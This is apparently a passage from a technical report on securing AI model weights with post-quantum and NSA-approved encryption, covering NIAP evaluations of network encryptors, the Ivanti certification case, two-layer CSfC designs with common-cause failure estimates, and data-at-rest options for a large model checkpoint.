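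The choice between a hybrid and ML-KEM alone matters less in practice than the dispute suggests, because a hybrid helps only if somebody breaks ML-KEM before a quantum computer can break elliptic curves. Once a quantum computer can do that, the elliptic curve adds no protection, even for hybrid traffic recorded years earlier. But if ML-KEM failed in 2029 and the first suitable quantum computer arrived in 2040, a hybrid would keep a 2027 transfer of model weights secret for another 11 years, which is longer than most weights need to stay secret.

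That benefit requires very little extra bandwidth, since SecP384r1MLKEM1024 adds 194 bytes to a handshake of nearly 27,000. The NSA's concern about complexity is more serious, but it carries less weight for TLS now that RFC 10024 specifies how to combine the algorithms. The concern is stronger for signatures, where adding a second algorithm helps less because a flaw in ML-DSA would not expose old traffic.

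A vendor that sells to the US, German and French governments can use largely the same IPsec key exchange for all three, because the NSA's profile combines classical P-384 with post-quantum ML-KEM-1024. Authentication is harder to share because the NSA's profile accepts only ML-DSA-87, while the BSI and ANSSI have generally wanted a classical signature alongside it.

For TLS, the vendor needs one configuration with ML-KEM-1024 alone for American national security systems and another with a hybrid for European customers who follow their agencies' advice. One server can support both, since Becker and Jenkins let a device connect to non-compliant equipment as long as the device prefers the compliant option. But the hybrid connections would not count as compliant, and the vendor would have to test both modes. The NSA's choices also affect products outside the United States. In *Comments on CNSA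 2.0 Draft Profiles* (2025), the Swedish company Ericsson credits the NSA's earlier profiles with strengthening its own rules and those for mobile networks.

A private AI lab can use either a hybrid or ML-KEM alone. For transfers of weights between sites, IPsec with P-384 and ML-KEM-1024 would give it the protection of a hybrid while following the NSA's draft. For TLS it has to choose between the two, and the hybrid SecP384r1MLKEM1024 is the better option unless a government contract requires ML-KEM alone.

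## What does a NIAP evaluation test in a network encryptor?

A NIAP evaluation tests how a network device handles administrator access, updates, logs and keys. It tests the encryption of traffic passing through the device only if the vendor adds the MACsec or VPN gateway module to the evaluation. About half of NIAP's network device evaluations in fiscal year 2024 included neither module.

### The protection profile and the security target

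The protection profile for routers, switches, firewalls and VPN gateways is the *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025) from ND iTC, an international group of vendors, testing laboratories and certification bodies. The profile is now at version 4.0, but ND iTC also lists version 3.0e, from December 2023, as current.

The vendor writes a security target, a document that states how its product meets the profile. The target must include every mandatory requirement. Some of the vendor's choices add further requirements. For example, a device that uses IPsec to reach its log server must also meet the profile's IPsec rules. The vendor can add optional requirements only from the profile's list. This makes products easier to compare, but a vendor gets no credit for a stronger design.

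ND iTC's (2025) instructions for laboratories divide the work into reading the vendor's description of the product, reading the administrator's manual and running tests. The product fails if the laboratory cannot successfully complete even one activity, unless the certification body agrees that the activity does not apply. To test logging, for example, the laboratory triggers each event in the profile's tables and compares the log entry with the manual. An entry about a certificate problem must give the reason, such as an expired certificate or an invalid signature.

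### What the network device profile covers

The profile is mainly about preventing an attacker from taking over the device. The device must:

- authenticate its administrators and protect their remote sessions with an encrypted protocol
- check the source and content of each update cryptographically before installing it
- record security events and send the records to a log server over an encrypted channel
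- protect stored keys and passwords, and destroy keys it no longer needs
- test its own security functions

These checks matter for encryption because an attacker who controlled a switch could read every MACsec frame it decrypts. But ND iTC explicitly excludes the protection of traffic that only crosses the device, so a switch could forward the reference model's weights unencrypted and still pass the evaluation.

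ND iTC also assumes that the owner keeps the device in a secure place and that its administrators are honest. The profile therefore does not require tamper protection, and the evaluation does not test whether the device can resist a skilled attacker who opens the chassis to probe its circuit boards. FIPS 140-3's physical security rating addresses that kind of attack.

### Tests of MACsec and IPsec

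NIAP's *PP-Module for MACsec Ethernet Encryption* (2026) adds requirements for encrypting traffic, including 256-bit AES keys. The laboratory connects the product to another MACsec device and, for some tests, places a computer between them to intercept and alter frames. NIAP specifies these tests, among others:

- **Key agreement:** The laboratory captures the messages that distribute a session key and checks that the key inside them is encrypted.
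- **Tampering:** It changes one bit of a data frame and one bit of a key agreement message. The product must discard both.
- **Impersonation:** It changes the identifier of the sending device. The product must ignore the traffic and log that it did so.
- **Unexpected traffic:** It sends frames of every protocol type, and the product must discard all but the few types the module permits.
- **Key wrapping:** The product encrypts 500 sample messages with the algorithm that protects session keys, then decrypts 500 more. It must detect the 100 forgeries among them.

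The module also requires replay protection. An attacker can record a valid frame and send it again without knowing the key, but the receiver can recognise an old frame by its number and discard it. The product must log each replay attempt it detects.

These tests would catch serious mistakes, such as a device that never checks the authentication tag. They are weaker at detecting repeated initialisation vectors. In one test, the evaluator checks that encrypted packets look random, but different packets encrypted with a repeated vector could also look random. The laboratory learns how the product constructs its vectors by reading the vendor's description.

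NIAP has a separate module for VPN gateways, which use IPsec to protect traffic between sites. ND iTC's *Allowed-with list* (2026) shows that, at the end of March, vendors could combine version 1.3 of this module only with the older network device profile. Version 1.3 dates from August 2023, a year before NIST published the ML-KEM standard. A gateway evaluated against it may support ML-KEM, but its listing is not good evidence that anyone has tested it.

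Neither type of evaluation measures throughput, so an encryptor could pass every test at a low frame rate and then drop traffic at 400 Gb/s. The laboratory also doesn't have the product's source code. It examines the external interfaces, tests the product's behaviour and searches public sources for known vulnerabilities, so it would probably miss a deliberate backdoor that ordinary traffic does not trigger.

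The vendor may write some of the tests. For MACsec, the evaluator can watch the vendor run these tests if they match NIAP's instructions. This saves work on complicated equipment but makes the result less independent.

### How many products does NIAP evaluate?

NIAP completes about 80 evaluations a year, and nearly half are of network devices. The 2023 figures come from Rolf's *Secure by Design/Secure to Market/Secure by Default* (2023), and the 2024 figures come from Rolf's later presentation.

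| | Fiscal year 2023 | Fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All evaluations | 77 | 81 |
| Network devices | 47% | 48% |
| Application software | 31% | 26% |
| Mobile devices | 12% | 10% |
| Drive encryption | 6% | 9% |
| Operating systems | None listed | 5% |
| Other | 4% | 3% |

Rolf also lists the modules that vendors combined with the network device profile:

| Modules | Fiscal year 2023 | Fiscal year 2024 |
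|---|---|---|
| MACsec, alone or with others | 4 | 12 |
| VPN gateway without MACsec | 12 | 6 |
| Neither | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 36 | 36 |

The 2024 breakdown seems to omit about three devices, since 48% of 81 is 39. MACsec evaluations tripled, but the numbers are so small that one or two manufacturers could account for the increase. One evaluation can cover several models, and the 77 evaluations in 2023 covered 264 product configurations.

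### Algorithm certificates and the life of a listing

Besides NIST's algorithm certificates, NIAP requires an entropy certificate, which a vendor can reuse for several NIAP evaluations and for FIPS 140-3.

An algorithm certificate is no longer enough if the NSA does not approve the algorithm. atsec's *What NIAP’s Latest CAVP Mapping Means for CNSA Compliance* reports that a NIAP table of permitted algorithms now overrides the protection profiles in every evaluation under the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria, which version 4.0 of the network device profile uses. A vendor therefore can't select AES-128 in such an evaluation, even where the profile allows it.

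Products evaluated abroad can be included on NIAP's list because the Common Criteria countries recognise one another's certificates. These products may support other algorithms, but they must have a mode that allows only NSA-approved algorithms, and the manual must explain how to turn it on. A customer who leaves that mode off could be using an unapproved algorithm on a listed product.

According to Rolf's 2023 presentation, a NIAP listing typically lasts two years, with a possible third year. A few product types can stay listed for up to five years, the normal term of a FIPS 140-3 certificate. A manufacturer of network encryptors must therefore return to NIAP more often than to NIST.

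### Policy Letter 33

NIAP's Policy Letter 33 sets dates for ending evaluations of products with older algorithms. Products must first meet CNSA 1.0, the NSA's previous list, which requires AES-256 but permits the P-384 elliptic curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. Later, they must meet CNSA 2.0. The dates below come from *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, an account of the letter by the testing laboratory atsec.

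| Date | What NIAP will do |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Stop accepting products for evaluation unless they comply with at least CNSA 1.0 |
| 1 July 2027 | Stop posting products that do not comply with CNSA 1.0 |
| 1 January 2028 | Stop accepting products for evaluation unless every cryptographic function complies with CNSA 2.0 |
| 1 January 2029 | Stop posting products that do not comply with CNSA 2.0 |
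| Not yet set | Archive non-compliant products already on the list |

The 2028 requirement is demanding because it covers "every cryptographic function". An encryptor that protected its IPsec traffic with ML-KEM-1024 would still fail if it checked firmware updates with RSA signatures or used elliptic curves for remote administration.

NIAP will also give priority to products that fully comply with CNSA 2.0 and review wholly non-compliant products last. A vendor that submits a non-compliant product late in 2026 could complete the evaluation and still miss the July 2027 cut-off for posting. If the product is posted in time, its listing can last no more than two years and cannot be extended.

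atsec attributes the timing largely to Executive Order 14412, but the order's own deadlines exclude national security systems. The 2027 purchasing date in the Committee on National Security Systems' Policy 15 is a more direct reason.

NIAP can keep posting CNSA 1.0 products for two years after the purchasing rule takes effect, so a listing from 2027 or 2028 doesn't prove quantum resistance. A buyer who needs it will have to check the algorithms in the security target. A CNSA 1.0 product posted on the last day of 2028 for the usual two years will stay listed until the end of 2030, which is also Policy 15's deadline for phasing out older equipment.

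### The Ivanti case

NIAP certified two Ivanti products in 2024 while attackers were exploiting flaws in them. Connect Secure is a VPN, and Policy Secure controls which users and devices can join a network. The DoD Office of Inspector General reconstructed what happened:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–6 October 2023 | The laboratory searches public records for vulnerabilities |
| 15 December 2023 | The laboratory completes its evaluation reports |
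| 10 January 2024 | Ivanti discloses two serious vulnerabilities |
| 29 January 2024 | The NSA issues an emergency directive |
| 6 February 2024 | The laboratory searches again and partly retests the patched products |
| 8 February 2024 | Ivanti discloses a fifth vulnerability |
| 23 February 2024 | NIAP certifies both products |
| 14 May 2024 | The Inspector General's office alerts NIAP |
| 27 June 2025 | NIAP certifies newer versions |
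| 30 July 2025 | The original versions are still on the list |

NIAP officials told the Inspector General that they had not known about the fifth vulnerability or Ivanti's replacement patches. NIAP's procedures did not require them to repeat the search before certifying a product or to check whether a directive prohibited its use.

The laboratory also never tested the VPN, the product's main function, because Ivanti chose to have Connect Secure evaluated against the network device profile but not the VPN profile. This was unusual, since more than 97% of the VPNs on NIAP's list had been evaluated against a VPN profile. But the list did not clearly show which features the laboratory had tested, so a buyer had to work that out from long technical documents.

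NIAP now requires the profile to cover "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed", according to atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*. NIAP also agreed to repeat the search for vulnerabilities before certification and, by February 2026, to show on its list both tested and untested features.

The Inspector General's September 2025 report made six recommendations. One was closed by the time of the report, and four were agreed but awaited evidence that NIAP had carried them out. The remaining one, to remove the Ivanti products, was unresolved because NIAP had removed the 2024 versions but not those it certified in June 2025. Buyers should therefore check current vulnerability notices even for a listed product.

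### Does any profile fit the network hardware in an AI cluster?

An Ethernet switch with MACsec fits the profiles well. A network card does not, because the network device profile applies to a complete device with an infrastructure role, including its chassis. Under the MACsec module, a device that contains an Ethernet card is entirely inside the boundary, so the laboratory would have to evaluate the whole server. An AI server would then conflict with the network device profile's ban on general-purpose computing on the device.

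A DPU comes closer to qualifying as a network device, because it could authenticate administrators and keep logs as a small router does. But it sits inside a server rather than in its own chassis, and many customers buy DPUs to run their own software, which the profile does not allow. A vendor might persuade NIAP to accept a locked-down DPU as a network device. Searching the Product Compliant List for specific models would show whether any vendor has.

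A lab could instead run an evaluated VPN gateway in a virtual machine on its servers, since the network device profile also covers virtual devices. But the evaluation usually excludes the physical server and its network card. If the gateway used the card's encryption engine to increase speed, that engine would be excluded too. The MACsec module covers only hardware appliances, so a virtual device can't be evaluated against it.

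Some AI clusters use InfiniBand instead of Ethernet. An InfiniBand switch is a network device with its own chassis, so a laboratory could probably test its administration, updates and logs. But a listing would give no assurance about the traffic the switch carries, because the MACsec module applies only to Ethernet and a vendor can't add its own requirements for InfiniBand encryption to the security target.

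Central management could complicate the evaluation further, because InfiniBand switches depend on a subnet manager, a program that may run on a separate server. If the switches need a separate management system to meet the profile's requirements, the laboratory must evaluate the two together. The profile does not support this joint evaluation if the same system also manages other kinds of products.

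In the reference cluster, a lab could look for evaluated Ethernet switches for one end of each of the 16,384 links, but the profiles offer no clear way to evaluate the cards at the other end. The profiles suit the links between data centres better, because a lab can put a stand-alone encryptor at each end.

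## Why does the NSA ask for two independent layers of commercial encryption?

The NSA asks for two layers because it does not rely on any single commercial product to protect classified data. A NIAP evaluation can miss serious flaws, as the Ivanti case showed. With two layers, an attacker who gets through one still has to get through the other. How much the second layer helps depends on how often a single mistake or attack would defeat both.

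### How a Type 1 encryptor differs from a CSfC solution

The NSA examines a Type 1 encryptor closely enough to let it protect classified data alone. Under CSfC, the agency accepts a shallower commercial evaluation of each product and relies on the second product in case the first fails.

| | Type 1 encryptor | CSfC solution |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | A manufacturer builds the complete device | The customer or an integrator assembles it from listed products |
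| Who checks it | The NSA certifies the device | Commercial laboratories test each product, NIAP certifies it, and the NSA decides whether to list it |
| Layers of encryption | One | Two |
| Who accepts the risk | The authorising official, relying on the NSA's certification of the device | The NSA for the published design; the authorising official for the system as built |
| Registration under CSfC | None | With the NSA, normally renewed every year |

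The commercial route can be easier to build into equipment. Curtiss-Wright's *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion* describes it as far less burdensome for networks on aircraft, ships and ground vehicles, though the company sells CSfC products and has an interest in saying so. Recent rules on secret keys may be narrowing the difference. Asked by customers whether these rules make CSfC as complex as Type 1 equipment, CACI (2025), another supplier, responds that its software automates the work.

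A customer begins with a capability package, which describes what the NSA wants customers to build, and a risk assessment, which describes the dangers that remain. Anyone can download the package, but the assessment is classified. According to the NSA's *Capability Packages*, every package has an assessment, which government customers get over classified networks. A private AI lab can therefore read only the package.

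The customer next chooses products, builds the system and fills in a checklist of the package's requirements. A customer that cannot meet a requirement must ask the NSA for a deviation. The NSA's *Multi-Site Connectivity Registration Form*, which dates from an earlier version of the package, has a box for resubmitting a solution that the agency did not approve, so registering a solution does not guarantee approval.

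The customer's duties continue after approval. The NSA's *Archived Components List* names products that customers can no longer use in new registrations. Customers already using one of these products have two years from its removal to replace it.

The NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSFC) Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package* (2012), a forerunner of the current design, warned that using it beyond national security or appropriate defence systems was at "the data owner's own risk".

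### One packet between two sites

A CSfC network has three zones, which the NSA names by colour. The red network carries plaintext, the gray network carries data with one layer of encryption, and the black network carries data with both layers. Each site has an inner encryptor between red and gray and an outer encryptor between gray and black. The black network connects the sites, and the design assumes that an attacker can read and alter everything on it.

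Suppose a server at site A sends part of the reference model's weights to a server at site B. The inner layer is IPsec and the outer layer is MACsec.

1. The server sends an ordinary packet across the red network to the inner gateway.
2. The inner gateway encrypts the whole packet, including the servers' addresses, under a key that it shares only with the inner gateway at site B. It adds a new header addressed to that gateway and sends the result into the gray network.
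3. The outer MACsec device puts the packet in an Ethernet frame and encrypts it under a different key. This hides the gateways' addresses as well.
4. The frame crosses the black network. An eavesdropper sees the Ethernet addresses of the two outer devices, the frame's length and the time it was sent.
5. The outer device at site B checks the frame's tag, discards the frame if anyone has altered it, and otherwise removes the outer layer.
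6. The inner gateway makes its own check, removes the inner layer and delivers the original packet to the server.

MACsec works here only if the sites have a direct fibre or a carrier service that delivers Ethernet frames unchanged. Internet routers could not forward the frame in step 4 because its Internet address is encrypted. *CSfC Overview* (Dunker and Green) describes a design for the public Internet, which adds a firewall on the black side of each outer encryptor. Both layers would then be IPsec.

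The two layers use little extra bandwidth. IPsec adds 56 bytes to a 1,500-byte packet and MACsec adds up to 32 more, for a total of about 6%, or about 120 GB on a 2 TB transfer. With 9,000-byte packets, the overhead falls to about 1%. Packet size is a larger nuisance. After the first encryption, a 1,500-byte packet exceeds the usual Ethernet limit, so the gray network must accept bigger packets or the servers must send smaller ones.

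The number of layers an attacker faces depends on where the attacker is.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can read | Layers still to break |
|---|---|---|
| The black network | Frame sizes, timing and the outer devices' addresses | Two |
| An outer encryptor or the gray network | The above, plus the inner gateways' addresses | One |
| An inner gateway or the red network | The weights themselves | None |

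The outer layer still helps if the inner gateway is compromised, because it limits where stolen data can go. The gateway could copy the weights into a packet addressed to the attacker, but the outer device would encrypt that packet and deliver it only to site B. To get the data out, the attacker would need a second foothold or would have to leak it very slowly through the timing and size of packets.

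These protections depend on managing the two layers separately. If both layers use certificates, each needs its own certificate authority, because an attacker who took over a shared one could issue false credentials for both. The layers also need different administrators and management computers, since an administrator with passwords for both could switch off both. A MACsec layer with pre-shared keys needs no certificate authority, but the people who run the inner gateways must still not have access to its keys.

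### How much does the second layer help?

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 0.001 chance of defeating each layer in a given year. If the two layers fail independently, the chance that the attacker defeats both that year is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Independence is hard to achieve, however. Reliability engineers allow for this by assuming that a fraction β of each layer's failures has a cause that defeats both. If each layer fails with probability p, then:

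P(both fail) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both layers fail | Improvement over one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000 times |
| 0.1% | 0.000002 | 500 times |
| 1% | 0.000011 | 91 times |
| 10% | 0.0001 | 10 times |
| 50% | 0.0005 | 2 times |
| 100% | 0.001 | None |

If only a tenth of failures share a cause, the system is 100 times more likely to fail than multiplying the two products' failure probabilities would suggest. Reducing that share from 10% to 1% helps about as much as making both products ten times less likely to fail. A third layer would add almost no protection if the shared causes defeated it too.

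The model also treats attacks as random faults, which makes the design look safer than it is, because an attacker can deliberately look for shared weaknesses. The two failures also don't have to happen at the same time. Someone who has recorded a transfer could steal the outer layer's keys this year and learn four years later that the inner layer's keys were predictable. Over five years, each layer's chance of failure rises to about 0.005, and the chance of losing both rises to 0.000025, or 25 times the one-year figure, even without any shared cause.

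Several causes could plausibly defeat both layers:

- Both products use the same cryptographic library, operating system or encryption chip, and it has a flaw.
- Both layers use IPsec, and somebody finds a flaw in the protocol itself. Using MACsec for one layer avoids this.
- Somebody breaks an algorithm that both layers use. Different manufacturers are no help here, because the NSA prescribes one suite of algorithms for everyone.
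- One faulty random number generator produces the keys for both layers.
- An attacker steals the credentials of someone who manages both layers, or tampers with a supplier that serves both manufacturers.
- An intruder reaches the red network, where the data has no encryption to break.

Nobody outside government can say what β is for a real CSfC solution. If the NSA has estimated it, the figure is probably in the classified risk assessments.

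### What counts as independent?

The NSA originally required the two layers to come from different manufacturers. The NSA's *CSfC Components List* explains that one manufacturer may now supply both if it can show that the products are sufficiently independent. The manufacturer must document the similarities and differences between their:

- cryptographic hardware
- main software, including the operating system
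- cryptographic libraries
- development teams

The code bases must be "significantly different". The manufacturer must also document how it keeps the supply chain risk no greater than it would be with two vendors. The NSA then reviews the documents and decides.

The NSA still accepts two different manufacturers as independent, and its published rule does not require them to compare their products as a single manufacturer must. The newer single-manufacturer route is stricter in this respect. Two companies could build their gateways on the same open-source library and still count as diverse, while a single company would have to disclose that overlap. A careful customer should ask both vendors which libraries and encryption chips they use.

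Company names are a weak test of whether two layers are independent, because companies merge. HPE bought Juniper in 2025, and one switch now appears on the NSA's list as "HPE Juniper". The sale put HPE Aruba gateways and Juniper routers under one owner but changed no code. A customer who wanted to combine them would have to ask the NSA whether they still count as diverse.

The NSA names five approved pairs in which both layers come from the same manufacturer. Three are from Samsung, one is from Curtiss-Wright and one is from KLC Group. All five protect data stored on phones or drives, and none is a pair of network encryptors, so someone connecting two sites should plan on buying from two companies.

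### Which network products can a customer choose?

The products that can encrypt traffic between sites are mainly routers, switches and firewalls. The table shows the number of entries on the NSA's list in about mid-2026, when the most recent certification on it was dated 17 June. One entry can cover dozens of models, and some products appear in more than one category.

| Category | Entries | From Cisco | Other manufacturers |
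|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec VPN gateways | 23 | 15 | Berryville, HPE Aruba, Juniper, Palo Alto Networks, Persistent Systems, SonicWall |
| MACsec devices | 11 | 4 | Ciena, Juniper (including HPE Juniper), Nokia, Persistent Systems |
| Traffic filtering firewalls | 20 | 11 | Berryville, F5, HPE Aruba, Juniper, Klas, Palo Alto Networks, SonicWall |

Cisco's large share matters because of the diversity rule. A customer with Cisco equipment in one layer has eight other gateway entries or seven other MACsec entries to choose from for the second. It could, for example, put a Palo Alto firewall in the inner layer and a Cisco or Nokia router in the outer one. The model number of one line card in Cisco's ASR 9000 entry suggests ten 400 Gb/s ports, but being listed is not evidence of how fast a product encrypts.

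To join the list, a manufacturer must sign an agreement to fix vulnerabilities promptly. The NSA decides product by product, and also considers the company's record of fixing vulnerabilities, its supply chain and any foreign ownership or influence. This partly fills the gap that the Ivanti case exposed in NIAP's process.

The NSA sometimes prefers current software to the tested configuration. The laboratory evaluated Cisco's virtual firewall, a gateway that runs as software on a server, with version 7.0 of VMware's ESXi, the program that hosts it. The NSA tells customers to install the firewall on version 8.0 and request a deviation from the rule on evaluated configurations. It gives no reason, but VMware's end of support for version 7.0 is a likely one.

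The list includes no network card or DPU of the kind found in AI clusters. The plug-in network modules it names are for Cisco's routers and switches, and its category for general-purpose computing platforms is empty. A lab would need 65,536 points of encryption to put two layers on each of the reference cluster's 16,384 links, two at each end of every link. Half of them would be on the server side, where no listed product fits.

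However, the NSA's design for connecting sites would not require this. The NSA describes it as protecting classified information "as it travels across an untrusted network". If the whole cluster were in a building approved for classified work, its fabric could be part of the red network and carry plaintext. The two layers would begin where the traffic left the site. A lab that copied only this part of the regime would therefore protect the links between its data centres well but leave the traffic between its accelerators unchanged.

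### The current packages and post-quantum keys

The NSA revised most of its network packages on 27 March 2026. A separate package covers stored data.

| Package or annex | Version | Purpose | Post-quantum provisions in the NSA's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Site Connectivity | 1.3.0 | Links between sites | None named |
| Mobile Access | 2.8.0 | Remote phones and computers | CNSA 2.0 requirements as objectives |
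| Campus WLAN | 3.2.0 | Classified Wi-Fi in controlled spaces | CNSA 2.0 algorithms as objectives |
| Tactical | 1.0.0 (July 2024) | Portable networks in the field | None named |
| Key Management annex | 3.0.0 | Certificates for both layers | CNSA 2.0 algorithms as objectives |
| Symmetric Key Management annex | 3.0.0 | Pre-shared keys | Pre-shared keys for quantum resistance |

Another annex, Enterprise Gray, lets an organisation run the multi-site, mobile and Wi-Fi designs together and manage their gray networks from one place. This reduces costs, but an attacker who took over the central management system could affect many sites at once.

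In these documents, a "threshold" requirement is the minimum the NSA will accept and an "objective" is what it prefers, so a customer can still register a solution that uses elliptic curves. That will be hard to reconcile with the 2027 date for new purchases, which Stern repeated the same month. The NSA will probably have to turn the objectives into thresholds, but it needs suitable products on its list first. The newest of the 23 gateway certifications dates from October 2025, five months before the agency added the objectives.

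Pre-shared keys fill the gap, and CACI says customers must add them to both layers of a multi-site solution and to the inner layer of a mobile one, using the IKEv2 extension in RFC 8784. According to CACI, a presidential memorandum required such keys on all national security systems by the end of 2023, and the NSA's annex was the only approved way for CSfC customers to comply. CACI also says many customers were behind schedule in early 2025. CACI sells a product that generates the keys, so it has a reason to read the requirement strictly and to stress the delays.

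Two layers that both establish their keys with elliptic curves give no protection against a quantum computer. Shor's algorithm breaks both, so they share a cause of failure and β for that attack is 100%. A pre-shared key on the inner layer alone would keep the data secret, but the attacker could still break the outer layer, leaving the customer reliant on one product. Pre-shared keys on both layers would keep both secure. By CACI's account, the rules for links between sites would keep two layers intact against a quantum attacker, while those for mobile users guarantee only one.

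The two layers' keys must be random and independent of each other, or they become another shared cause of failure. The Symmetric Key Management annex now has a revised rule on random number generation and an appendix of criteria for approving key generation systems.

MACsec customers have a further reason to use pre-shared keys. EAP-TLS needs an authentication server, and the list's category for those is empty. The NSA archived the last Cisco entry in December 2025. A lab that used pre-shared keys to connect each of five data centres directly to the other four would have ten links and need 20 keys, one for each layer of each link. Staff would have to install each key at both ends, so replacing every key would take 40 installations.

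## What would the NSA's data-at-rest rules require of a model checkpoint?

Under the NSA's data-at-rest rules, a model checkpoint would need two independent layers of encryption, each built from evaluated products and unlocked with its own secret. A lab could buy most of the parts today. The two layers would keep the checkpoint secret from someone who steals a drive, but not from an intruder who reads it from a running storage system.

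### What the capability package permits

The rules are in the NSA's Data-at-Rest capability package. Version 5.0 dates from November 2020, and its successor, 5.1.0, adds one more way to combine products. The package recognises four kinds of encryption. Hardware drive encryption runs in the drive or in a device in front of it, software drive encryption runs on the host computer, platform encryption is built into a phone or tablet, and file encryption protects individual files.

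| Permitted pair | Listed products that suit a storage server |
|---|---|
| Hardware drive and software drive | Yes |
| Two hardware drive products | A few, mostly for vehicles and aircraft |
| Two software drive products (new in 5.1.0) | Yes |
| Hardware drive and file | No listed file encryption for servers |
| Software drive and file | No listed file encryption for servers |
| Platform and file | None, because the platforms are phones and tablets |

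The NSA's Components List has no file encryption product suited to a model checkpoint. All three of its file encryption entries are versions of Samsung Knox, which runs on Samsung's mobile devices.

Each layer needs its own secret, which can be a random password, a random key on a USB token, or a smartcard. Tokens have an advantage because a password would need 40 random printable characters to be as hard to guess as a 256-bit key. The rules on password strength are now in the Key Management annex, and version 5.1.0 adds detail on when to require multi-factor authentication. The package also has optional features that restrict access by location, which would suit a storage array that should never leave its building.

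The package protects a device that is switched off, or on but not yet unlocked. In either state, the NSA accepts that the two layers of encryption can make a device holding classified data unclassified. It does not claim that they protect the device's integrity, since someone who finds a lost device could alter its firmware and return it. Each organisation must therefore define when a device counts as "lost", meaning outside its authorised users' control.

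A checkpoint store is almost never in the protected state. If it runs 99.9% of the time, it is off for less than nine hours a year. Version 5.0 added two use cases that come closer to a data centre, one for unattended operation and one for central management of many devices. A checkpoint store would probably need both, but its keys would still be in memory while it is running.

### Why unlocking and encryption have separate profiles

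NIAP evaluates drive encryption in two parts. Authorization acquisition (AA) checks a password, token or other credential and turns it into a value that can unlock the drive's key. The encryption engine (EE) uses that value to recover the key, then encrypts the data with it, normally using AES-XTS. Common Criteria's *collaborative Protection Profile for Full Drive Encryption* has a separate volume for each part because one company often makes the drive while another writes the software that unlocks it.

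With a password, the two halves work together as follows:

1. The AA component combines the password with a stored random value and runs the result through a deliberately slow function. The output is the "border encryption value".
2. The AA component passes this value to the encryption engine.
3. The engine uses the value to decrypt its stored copy of the data key, directly or through a chain of other keys.
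4. The engine keeps the data key in its working memory and uses it for every read and write until the device locks or loses power.

A weakness in either half can expose the data. An AA component that accepts a short PIN undermines the encryption even if the AES implementation is perfect, and a strong password doesn't protect the data if the engine can recover the data key without it. In 2018, researchers at Radboud University found the second fault in several Crucial and Samsung drives. The firmware compared the password with a stored one but did not use it to decrypt the data key, so an attacker who altered the firmware could skip the comparison.

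The Common Criteria profiles therefore treat a drive encryption solution as complete only when it has both components. The NSA applies the same rule to its hardware list, so a product listed only for AA needs a listed EE product, and vice versa. A customer who wants to use an unlisted component has to ask the NSA for a deviation.

The Common Criteria profiles are meant to protect data on a lost device. They assume that users do not leave a device unattended until it has switched off or entered a power-saving state that clears its keys. An office worker can meet that condition with a laptop, but a lab can't meet it with storage that a training run is using.

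### Choosing parts for the 14 TB checkpoint

The NSA's list has 13 entries for hardware drive encryption and 11 for software drive encryption. Of the hardware entries, five cover both the encryption engine and authorization acquisition (AA), four cover only the engine, and four cover only AA. Many of the products in both categories are rugged recorders and storage units for aircraft or vehicles. None of the SanDisk, Samsung and KIOXIA data-centre drives discussed earlier is on the list.

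Two listed product lines come in forms that fit a data centre. Seagate's Secure NVMe drives have been on the list since 2024, and Cigent's drives in two common server formats, U.2 and E3.S, joined it in June 2026. Both are engines only, so the lab also needs a product to unlock them.

NetApp, which makes data-centre storage arrays, has two relevant products in ONTAP, the arrays' operating system. NetApp Storage Encryption unlocks self-encrypting drives and is listed for AA only. NetApp Volume Encryption encrypts volumes, which are sections of the array that behave like separate disks. It encrypts the data in software before it reaches the drives and is listed for both halves. The newest listed version of both products is ONTAP 9.16.1, certified in February 2026.

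The table compares an array built from these parts with a design that uses ordinary Linux servers. LUKS is the standard format for drive encryption on Linux, and CACI has had its own version evaluated.

| | NetApp array | Linux storage servers |
|---|---|---|
| Outer layer: encryption engine | Seagate Secure NVMe drives | Cigent U.2 or E3.S drives |
| Outer layer: authorization acquisition | NetApp Storage Encryption | Cigent PBA software |
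| Inner layer: both halves | NetApp Volume Encryption | CACI Archon LUKS |
| Manufacturer in both layers | NetApp | None |

Both designs pair hardware drive encryption with software drive encryption, which the package allows. In the NetApp array, ONTAP encrypts the checkpoint under the volume's key, then sends the ciphertext to the drives, which encrypt it again under their own keys.

The two layers of the NetApp design may not be independent enough for the NSA. Seagate makes the outer layer's engine, but NetApp's ONTAP software unlocks it and also provides the whole inner layer. NetApp is not among the manufacturers that the NSA has approved to supply both layers, and the agency's published rule does not cover a layer that combines parts from two companies. A customer should get an answer from the NSA on whether the design qualifies before buying. Even if the NSA accepts it, a flaw in ONTAP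 could expose the secrets for both layers.

NetApp also normally supports only drives it has qualified for its arrays. A lab would need NetApp to confirm that the drives it supplies are the exact models Seagate had evaluated. If they are not, the outer layer would have no listed engine, and the lab would need a deviation.

The Linux design clearly separates the manufacturers but leaves more work to the lab. Installing the free version of LUKS on a server would not count as using CACI's listed product. Someone at the lab would have to check that CACI's evaluation covers the lab's processors and operating system, and that Cigent's unlocking software, which runs before the operating system starts, can handle all the drives in a large server.

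Neither listing shows that the storage would be fast enough. Saving the 14 TB checkpoint in one minute requires 233 GB/s. The software layer runs on the storage system's processors and would need about 58 cores for that minute if each could encrypt 4 GB/s.

### Who holds the keys?

The NetApp array uses three kinds of secret:

| Secret | Purpose | Location while the array runs | Location of the permanent copy |
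|---|---|---|---|
| Volume key | Encrypts the checkpoint in ONTAP | The array's memory | The key manager |
| Drive's data key | Encrypts the ciphertext again | Inside the drive | Inside the drive, in encrypted form |
| Drive's authentication key | Unlocks the drive's data key | ONTAP, which sends it to the drive | The key manager |

The key manager can be part of the array or a separate server. Either way, if one key manager serves both layers, anyone who takes it over and gets the drives can read the checkpoint. Keeping the volume keys and the drives' authentication keys on separate servers with different administrators would prevent this, so a buyer should ask NetApp how to configure ONTAP that way.

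A separate key server adds another component to protect, and the NSA's list has no category for key servers. The connection between the server and the array also needs post-quantum key establishment, because it carries keys that an eavesdropper could record.

### Reboot, drive failure and disposal

After a reboot, the array must get its secrets again, and how it gets them largely determines whether a thief who takes the whole array can read it.

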